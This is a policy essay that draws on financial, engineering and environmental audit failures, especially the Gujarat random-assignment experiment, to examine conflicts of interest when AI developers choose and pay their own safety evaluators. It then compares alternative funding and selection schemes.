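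The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged the Brazilian mining company Vale with manipulating dam safety audits from 2016 onward. According to a summary by NYU Law, the SEC alleged that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain stability declarations. Vale denied the charges, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). In March 2023, it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle them.

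With two firms already dismissed, p was probably close to 1. Yet the inequality does not fully explain why TÜV SÜD signed. In May 2019 the Brazilian courts barred it from issuing new certificates, and by 2024 more than 1,400 plaintiffs were claiming over €582 million from it in Munich. If L were €582 million and V were the €4 million of contracts, refusing to sign would have been the better financial choice once the chance of exposure passed 0.7%. V was surely larger, because TÜV SÜD wanted to grow in Brazilian mining, and the claims may fail, since the company denies liability. But even if V were €40 million, the threshold would be only 7%.

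A likelier explanation is that the people who faced the decision would not bear most of the loss. A local team that loses its main client suffers within months, while the parent company and its insurers pay for a disaster years later. The BBC could not establish how far up TÜV SÜD's management the decision went. The legal consequences have been slow. A criminal trial of defendants including four TÜV SÜD employees opened in Brazil in February 2026. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that hearings will run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation around the end of 2026, nearly eight years after the collapse, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

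Financial audits provide better evidence than a single disaster of how often clients punish honest auditors. Since the early 2000s, American law has required auditors to report serious weaknesses in the controls that large listed companies use to keep their accounts accurate. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) examined what happened to audit offices that reported such weaknesses, focusing on the clients they had not criticised. Offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly. An earlier version of the study covered 885 offices of 358 firms over 13 years. According to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, the main result was that fees at offices that reported a weakness grew about 8% less the following year than if they had reported none, in addition to what the offices lost when criticised clients left. Quartz reports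 that each reported flaw was associated with a 2.2% drop in client growth.

These offices may have differed in other ways that explain some of their slower growth. But if companies do avoid auditors with a reputation for strictness, pV understates what an auditor loses by being honest. In the invented example, losing a further 1 million in business from other clients would raise the threshold for q from 0.13 to about 0.17.

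A 2023 study by Ashleigh Bakke and colleagues, as described by Thomson Reuters, found that individual audit partners also suffered professionally after issuing adverse opinions on clients' controls. The consequences were worst when the client was important and when the opinion was likely to be more subjective. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where there are few large developers and little agreement about what counts as a dangerous result.

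### Selling other services to the same client

An auditor that also sells a client advice has more to lose by disagreeing with it. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, charged the energy company Enron $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services for the year 2000. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on transactions with partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. As Enron's auditor, Andersen then had to judge whether the company had accounted for those same transactions properly.

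In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was aggressive, but they decided to keep it. An email written after the meeting recorded that fees might reach $100 million a year. Five years of such fees would put V at $500 million. In March 2001, Andersen removed one of its in-house accounting experts from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. He had objected to some of Enron's accounting methods.

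Enron restated its accounts in November 2001, cutting four years of reported profits by almost $600 million, and went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

Andersen's audit fees from Enron alone gave it $25 million a year to protect. Consulting doubled that amount and involved Andersen in designing what it had to check, which seems reason enough to separate the two jobs. Enron does not prove that consulting fees corrupt audits in general, and later research on the question has reached conflicting results. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The same combination of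 jobs may appear in AI, since firms that evaluate models can also sell developers testing tools, security advice or help with interpretability. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to such a service than to an audit, which is harmless as long as nobody later treats it as an independent check.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A client can get a favorable opinion without threatening its auditor by choosing one who already agrees with it. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports research in which companies in financial trouble obtained better opinions this way, either by switching auditors or by keeping one they expected to be amenable. Earlier evidence was mixed.

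Shopping for a lenient evaluator probably did its greatest damage in credit ratings. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold slices of them to investors, many of whom could buy only securities with high ratings. The bank chose and paid the rating agency. It could ask several agencies what rating they expected to give, hire the most generous and pay the others little or nothing. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion article against client-paid AI verifiers, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top AAA rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor.

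The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, published figures for Moody's, one of the three main credit rating agencies. Moody's earned $199 million from rating complex securities in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, when this work brought in 44% of its revenue. In 2006 it gave its top rating to about thirty mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

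Part of this failure had nothing to do with who paid the agencies. Their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country, and an agency paid by investors might well have made the same mistake. A study of company bonds by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn comes closer to isolating the effect of competition for clients. They found that ratings rose when a third agency entered a market that two had dominated (recounted in Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Issuers had another agency they could hire, and readers got less accurate information about the risk of default.

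American regulators had officially recognised the big credit rating agencies, so government approval of auditors does not stop clients from shopping among them. Demand for ratings also depended partly on rules that required investors to hold highly rated securities, so banks needed a rating whether or not anyone believed it. AI developers could likewise come to need audits whether or not anyone trusts them, if the law attaches a benefit to having one. For instance, certification under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court without shielding it entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Compulsory audits would also create such demand. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, and AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically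 select and pay them.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The auditors discussed so far know the truth and decide whether to report it, but many biased audits are probably unintentional. Auditing requires judgement, and people tend to resolve doubtful questions in favour of whoever they work for while believing they are being fair.

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which they gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under examination had hired them, and the other half imagined that another firm doing business with that company had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules. The size of the effect is rather striking, given that no money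 was at stake and the client was imaginary. In a related experiment, students playing a seller's auditor valued a company more highly than students playing the buyer's auditor, even when the researchers rewarded them for accuracy.

In *Unintended consequences of material weakness reporting*, Bucaro and Estep found that auditors who had reported a serious weakness in a client's controls then accepted more aggressive accounting from that client than auditors who had reported no weakness. They attribute this to psychological licensing, the tendency to feel that one good deed excuses a lapse. Reminding auditors of the goal of audit quality reduced the effect. Payment played no part in the experiment, but the results suggest that a few harsh findings in a report are weak evidence that the auditor was strict about everything else.

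Unconscious bias limits what penalties can do. A higher q or L will deter an auditor who is weighing whether to hide a failure, but it will have less effect on one who sincerely believes the model passed. After the Brumadinho collapse, TÜV SÜD told Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine other dams because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". Engineers can make such choices one at a time without deciding to deceive anybody. An AI evaluator has similar freedom when it decides how hard to push a model for a dangerous answer, how many attempts to allow and what score counts as a pass.

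### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Supporters of private AI verifiers expect competition to improve the verifiers' work. Bennett and colleagues tested how competition affected vehicle emissions testing in New York State, where private inspectors enforce a public rule. They used records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. They earned little from the tests. Their profit came from servicing and repairs, which could exceed $2,200 a year for a single car. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. To keep a customer, a mechanic could erase the fault codes in a car's computer before the test, which sometimes let a car with a real fault pass. State inspectors made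 nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010, after which the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The researchers counted how many rivals each garage had within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After allowing for a car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each extra rival raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this meant that each extra rival led to a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth. The researchers roughly estimate that, over four years, competition let through at least 39,000 cars that would otherwise have failed.

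Pass rates might have been higher in areas with more garages for reasons other than leniency, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Owners of luxury cars seldom switched garages, and competition had almost no effect on those cars' pass rates. It also had no effect on cars from 2001 or later, which faced a stricter test that was harder to manipulate. For older cars, each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. An extra rival raised pass rates by about 0.29 points at new garages, compared with 0.07 at established ones, although new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than average.

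This pattern is hard to explain except by garages competing for customers. The study cannot prove causation, because nobody assigned garages to locations at random. An experiment in Gujarat, India, did randomly assign some factories to a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors, and its results also support the view that clients influence the auditors they choose and pay.

The findings about new firms and manipulable tests are both worrying for private AI verifiers. Nearly all verifiers would be new and in need of a first client. An evaluator also has much more discretion over a test for deception than a mechanic has over an onboard computer, and outsiders would struggle to tell a lenient evaluation from a strict one. Keeping the number of verifiers small may not prevent leniency. Connecticut plans to approve up to five, and in New York leniency was still rising when a garage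 gained its fifth rival. A study of garages can't establish a safe number of AI verifiers, but a handful would be enough to let a developer shop around.

AI verification differs from vehicle testing in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. A garage that fails one car loses a tiny part of its business, whereas a verifier that fails OpenAI could lose most of its income, so the pressure is much greater. But verifiers could compete on price, expertise and speed, which garages with a fixed fee could not, and skilled evaluators are currently so scarce that a good one can find other work. A theoretical model in Thanassoulis (2022) also gives some hope. In it, a market with many small firms does not lead to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes strong emotions. AI evaluators do specialise, in biology or deception for example, and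 many of their staff chose the work because they fear a catastrophe. These conditions may weaken as the field grows and hires people without that motivation.

### The case for letting clients choose and pay

Defenders of the client-pays model make a serious argument that concern for reputation restrains bias. A report is worth buying only if readers trust the auditor, and an auditor caught protecting one client risks losing its fees from all the others. In the terms of the inequality, L is far larger than any single V. *The Influence of Large Clients on Office-Level Auditor Reporting Decisions* (2000) examined whether local offices of the five largest accounting firms of the time treated their largest clients more leniently, as they should have if dependence on fees caused bias. It found no evidence that they did, which fits the view that a larger client also brings a greater risk of lawsuits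 and reputational damage.

Fourteen months later Enron went bankrupt. Andersen, one of the five firms, lost its clients, which is about as severe a penalty as a market can impose for a damaged reputation. But the threat of that penalty had not prevented the failure. Andersen had some $9 billion in annual revenue at risk, and in hindsight even $500 million in future fees from Enron was not worth a 6% chance of losing one year of that revenue. Either the partners thought exposure was very unlikely or they did not think about it in these terms. One case doesn't refute a study of many offices, because a few audits can go badly wrong even when the average is good, but for AI those few audits matter most.

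Reputation has changed auditors' behaviour in some circumstances. University of Arkansas' *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that the four largest firms paid more attention to their audits after bad press, and audit quality improved. The improvement was greater when a firm's other clients had the same problems as those in the news, and firms also became more careful when the press criticised a competitor. When there was no coverage, or it concerned something other than audit decisions, they charged less and finished sooner. Public criticism therefore seems to improve audits, but it has to be regular.

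Investors often don't punish auditors as the argument requires. Ege, Wang and Xu (2025), in *The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors*, examined 110 embarrassing events that reached the American media between 2007 and 2019, and found no systematic evidence that investors reacted negatively. Research described by CUHK Business School found that companies with a tarnished auditor could soften the effect on their own shares by publishing more forecasts, without changing auditor. The rating agencies were also punished lightly. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings before the financial crisis, and both remain in business. Scholl adds that governments are reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm because so few are left.

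When auditors' reputations did suffer, a public authority had usually exposed the failure. PwC's mainland Chinese firm audited Evergrande, a property developer that overstated its revenue by about $78 billion over two years. Lu, Sun and Huang write that market confidence in PwC eroded sharply as regulators revealed the extent of its role. The audit reports had found nothing wrong, so readers could not have learned this from them. Reputation thus depends on q, and a market for audits does little by itself to raise q. For AI developers, q may be especially low. Companies replace their models within months, and the public may never see results about models used only inside a company, as in the Transluce pilot. If harm does occur, it may be hard to trace to something an auditor should have caught.

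The arguments from speed and cost are stronger. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They describe auditors chosen by the auditee as "lenient for re-selection" but more flexible than public bodies, which hire slowly and have to build up expertise. They roughly estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. They would leave audits of governance and security largely to private firms under public oversight and involve public bodies directly in the most safety-critical tests of models. Their study describes how industries divide audits between public and private bodies but does not measure which division catches more failures.

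There are good reasons for developers to fund their own audits. A developer that releases a model every few weeks cannot wait a year for a government to hire an inspector, and it seems fair that the company creating the risk should pay for the checking. These reasons are much weaker support for letting developers choose the auditor, because a developer could pay just as quickly if somebody else made the choice. Choosing does let a developer pick people who understand its systems, which is valuable while expertise is scarce, but it also let Vale replace Tractebel with TÜV SÜD.

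## Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies no longer control who audits them or how much the auditor earns. They ran a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, together with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They randomly chose which factories faced the new rules, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect than the records of New York's garages.

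### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. For most of the plants discussed here, this meant hiring and paying a private firm to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The court added safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for filing false reports.

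Plants and auditors nevertheless told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

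The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
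3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

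Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the auditors reported that 93% of plants complied and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

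Auditors were apparently inventing readings and choosing values that would not attract attention. Their readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not, as they would have if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, probably because documenting a very low reading properly would have cost more.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate them. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, while back-checks found 14% there. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen it, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to better firms joining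 the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre the researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

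The regulator's enforcement record probably explains why honest audits hardly changed behaviour except at plants where it was likely to act on them. When it found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the estimate for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make it larger, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

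The design cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each alone. Two results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, although the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a back-check. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant can still bribe an auditor on a fixed fee if nobody rechecks the work, and a back-check gives only a weak incentive if the plant can reward leniency with another contract.

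The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones chosen by the polluter. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. The size of the result is more informative than its direction, which is unsurprising. The blogger also conceded that a credible trial created the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

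### What India kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's agreement, which came in 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by a body that helped fund the study. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But as of 2019, the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials scrutinised the audit reports instead, and a former official said that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. The 80% reduction came from the full set of reforms, so it may well overstate the effect of the version Gujarat kept.

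Other states were slow to copy Gujarat's scheme. 3ie found that regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on similar schemes but then changed nothing. Neither state had private environmental auditors to assign, whereas Gujarat had been certifying them since the 1990s.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment. The rules are less clear than the Gujarat experiment. One provision lets a project's owner assign an audit to a registered auditor, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and although they direct an agency to monitor auditors, its listed duties do not include random back-checks. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that a government productivity body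 has agreed to be that agency. The national rules could repeat Gujarat's omission on a much larger scale.

### Who picks, pays and dismisses

Random assignment is one of several ways to weaken an auditee's influence over its auditor. Each of the others gives that influence to another party with its own interests.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | New conflict |
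|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator, perhaps by lot | Auditee, at a fixed fee | Regulator | Auditor may avoid findings that embarrass the regulator |
| Licensed private regulators | Auditee, from a licensed list | Auditee | Auditee can switch; government can revoke the licence | The old client-pays conflict, with more power for the auditor |
| Levy or pooled fund | Fund | All auditees, perhaps with governments | Fund | Contributors share an interest in mild audits |
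| Payment by insurers | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | Insurer has little reason to look for harm it does not cover |
| Payment by customers | Customers or investors | Customers or investors | Whoever pays, while the auditee controls access | Payers may care only about their own use |
| Public body | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Political pressure |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and auditee, by agreement | Donors | Donors can stop paying; auditee can end access | Donors' beliefs and investments |

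A regulator that has publicly called a developer's safeguards adequate will not want an auditor to find them inadequate, and an auditor who depends on that regulator for work may take that into account. Choosing auditors by lottery mostly solves this problem. In Gujarat, software assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom.

Scholl points out that a lottery removes the competition that a market of private verifiers relies on. An evaluator that gets its work by chance has no commercial reason to invent a better test for deception. But a regulator can reward good work itself, rather than leave that to developers. In Gujarat, accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate. A regulator could likewise pay AI evaluators a bonus for finding faults, but only those that a second team confirms, since a bonus for every alleged fault would reward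 alarmism.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark's proposal, known as regulatory markets, goes further than auditing. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these firms but can choose which. The firm sets detailed requirements, checks compliance and can impose penalties, while the government supervises the firms and revokes the licences of those that fail. A related proposal from the non-profit Fathom makes participation voluntary and rewards it with some protection from lawsuits. Scholl says that Fathom's version lacks the penalties in Hadfield and Clark's, so a verifier's only real sanction would be to withdraw certification and lose the income that came with it.

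The argument for such a market is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that detailed laws will soon be out of date. Competing private firms could revise their methods much faster. But developers would choose and pay these firms, so lenient firms could attract customers, as lenient garages did in New York.

Supporters can reply that losing a licence would cost a private regulator far more than losing a customer. That reply holds only if the government can tell which private regulators are failing. It probably can for common harms. If chatbots supervised by one regulator gave dangerous medical advice twice as often as those supervised by another, a few months of data would show it. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such data, so a careless private regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years. The government could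 recheck their work instead of waiting for outcomes, but it would then need much of the expertise it hoped to leave to the market.

### Levies and pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from all the developers and chooses the auditors itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that came to about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what large American companies pay for their financial audits. Contributions would rise automatically as developers spent more.

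An independent non-profit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, including a record of red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws) and good internal security. Assessors would have to rotate off a developer after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

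Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists favours pooling money from companies and governments. When Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models in September 2026, it also said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic chose Accenture itself and, citing the urgency of the work, is paying it directly for now.

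The amounts in Koivula and Tlaie's 2025 plan may already be too small. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their programme over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, four times the plan's highest estimate for any one company. Evaluators who work inside a developer cost more than those who test a finished model from outside, so a fund would need a higher rate to pay for them.

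A bigger worry is that the industry as a whole becomes the client. No single developer could dismiss an auditor, but all of them would prefer to avoid embarrassing reports, and together they could press the fund for lenient criteria or reduce its budget. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, convene the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the fund.

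Independent management of the fund would help, but it can't force a developer to stay in. A levy set by law could, because developers would owe it regardless of what the auditors reported. The law would also have to require developers to accept the auditor the fund chooses. Otherwise, a developer could pay the levy and still keep the auditor out. Anthropic supports part of this approach and has proposed that governments require the most capable developers to engage independent evaluators. A levy would also shift developers' lobbying to the legislature that sets the rate, where it would be more public.

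### Payment by insurers

An insurer has a reason to want an honest audit, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Boiler inspection in Germany began partly with this incentive. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the first TÜV inspection company to that association. By 2018, a company with the TÜV name was certifying the Brumadinho dam for a fee from the mine's owner, an arrangement that lacked the insurer's incentive to judge the risk accurately.

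The Institute for Law and AI has reissued an AI Frontiers essay that argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers hired by developers. The insurer would assess the developer, or pay someone to do so, and its own capital would be at risk if the assessment was wrong. In another post, the institute compares this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the homeowner gains nothing from their safety and so spends too little on fire resistance. A company that insures most of the street gets much more of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

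Under a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers would have a similar reason to want their rivals audited strictly, because each would bear part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. They might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing with one another. But they might also want to use audits to slow rivals down, so a neutral party would have to choose the auditor.

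CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* raises the strongest objection, that insurers know too little to price the risk. They do not know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

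Supporters reply that requiring insurance by law would itself produce some of the missing information, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that would not let auditors in. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the institute's founder, Miles Brundage, was having many conversations with insurers, and that a specialist AI insurer had donated to the institute. That insurer was writing its own standards and would benefit if audits against them became routine, so insurers can have a commercial interest in auditing too.

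Access would not solve the problem of very large losses. Suppose a policy pays out at most 1 billion, and an accident causing 100 billion in damage has a 1% chance of happening each year. An audit that halves this chance saves the insurer an average of 5 million a year and society as a whole 500 million. If the audit costs 20 million, the insurer will not buy it. Insurance therefore works best for harms small enough to insure, but the worry about frontier AI is mostly about larger ones.

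Two proposals try to deal with this. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the money they put up if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence. This would raise the amount at stake, but investors would need good audits to price the bonds, and somebody would still have to choose the auditor.

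Trout (2024) proposes that a government agency run the insurance. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a risk-based fee for each training run, with independent experts taking part in the scheme. A government can take into account losses that would bankrupt a private insurer. But Trout recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training. Unless the formula also included audit results, a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by making the same model safer.

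### Customers, governments and donors

Customers and investors want the truth about a product because they rely on it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies had more business at stake, as one would expect if payment by companies biases ratings.

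Yet customers would probably buy too few audits. A thorough audit of a frontier model is expensive, and once one bank has paid for it, others can benefit from the findings, so each has a reason to wait. Customers also pay to protect themselves, so a retailer has more reason to pay for a test of whether a chatbot will insult shoppers than for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Scholl thinks some buyers may even prefer lightly supervised AI because it comes with more features. This arrangement would suit large buyers and investors better than ordinary customers, because large buyers could share the cost and investors putting billions into a developer can demand access before they sign.

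Public bodies don't have to please a paying client, but relying on them alone is risky. In Gujarat, the High Court brought in private auditors because public inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Staffing is still a problem in India, where nearly one in five posts at the central pollution regulator was vacant in May 2025, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the US government's AI testing centre has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, which leaves developers free to refuse. Legislators could give the centre a right of access and fund it from a levy. India's new rules are another compromise, in which private auditors do most of the work but a government official's report prevails if the two conflict.

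Donors can pay an evaluator now, without a new law or the developer's money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having METR work inside the company at METR's own expense. But donors have interests too. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a writer's claim that METR's funding ultimately comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has put Anthropic shares into a foundation. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says that all the shares are in the foundation and that he does not personally benefit from them.

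Even if the claim were right, it would not show that any donor had influenced METR's findings. But a foundation that owns part of a developer has more to give away when the developer prospers, so it would be wise for the foundation to sell the shares or leave the funding of evaluators to other donors. Philanthropy also leaves selection to the developer, which still decides whether to give an evaluator access. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

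### Can random assignment work with so few auditors?

Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, for 473 plants. AI has a handful of experienced evaluators and about half a dozen frontier developers. Suppose five evaluators were qualified and a regulator randomly assigned one to each developer every year. An evaluator would then have a one in five chance of being assigned the same developer again the next year, far higher than in Gujarat. But that chance would be the same whether its report was harsh or mild. The developer could not punish a harsh report by choosing another evaluator, so random assignment would keep its main benefit even in a very small field.

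However, the lottery would be much easier to rig. If the rules exclude evaluators that do other business with a developer, the developer can disqualify the strictest evaluator by hiring it for a minor job. This would hardly matter with forty evaluators, but with five it removes a fifth of the candidates. A developer could do the same with a power to reject staff on security grounds, like the one OpenAI has in the Transluce pilot. A government could do the security screening itself. It could also bar developers from giving other work to evaluators in the lottery, although small evaluators would need a guaranteed income to accept that.

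Back-checks would have to change as well. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 audits has a 96% chance of at least one, while an AI evaluator with one audit a year has a 20% chance. A regulator would therefore need to recheck part of every audit. An evaluation can contain thousands of tests, so a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of them if the developer kept the version of the model that was tested. Reruns would expose invented results but not a poor choice of tests, so the second evaluator should add some tests of its own.

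More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have, Jefferson Public Radio reports. That would make it easier to compare the groups' findings, but it would also occupy more of the few qualified people. This shortage might also make a regulator hesitate to disqualify a bad evaluator, since it would lose a fifth of its capacity.

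Yearly draws would also waste expertise, because an evaluator that had taken the time to learn one developer's systems would have to start again at another. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing. A regulator could draw an AI evaluator for three years, for example, and let neither side end the arrangement early. In a specialty such as biological weapons, there may be only one or two suitable groups, too few for a draw. The regulator could then appoint one directly for a fixed term, which would still prevent the developer from replacing it, the most important protection.

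## What AI evaluators depend on developers for

Even if a regulator chose and paid every AI evaluator, most evaluators would still depend on the developers they examine. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model to test. Evaluators also use developers' computing power free of charge, and they employ people who used to work for developers or may want to in future. Any of these ties could make an evaluator reluctant to write a harsh report.

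### Who funds the evaluators

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to 14 August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. CNBC (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years.

METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR refuses money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?* page, cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

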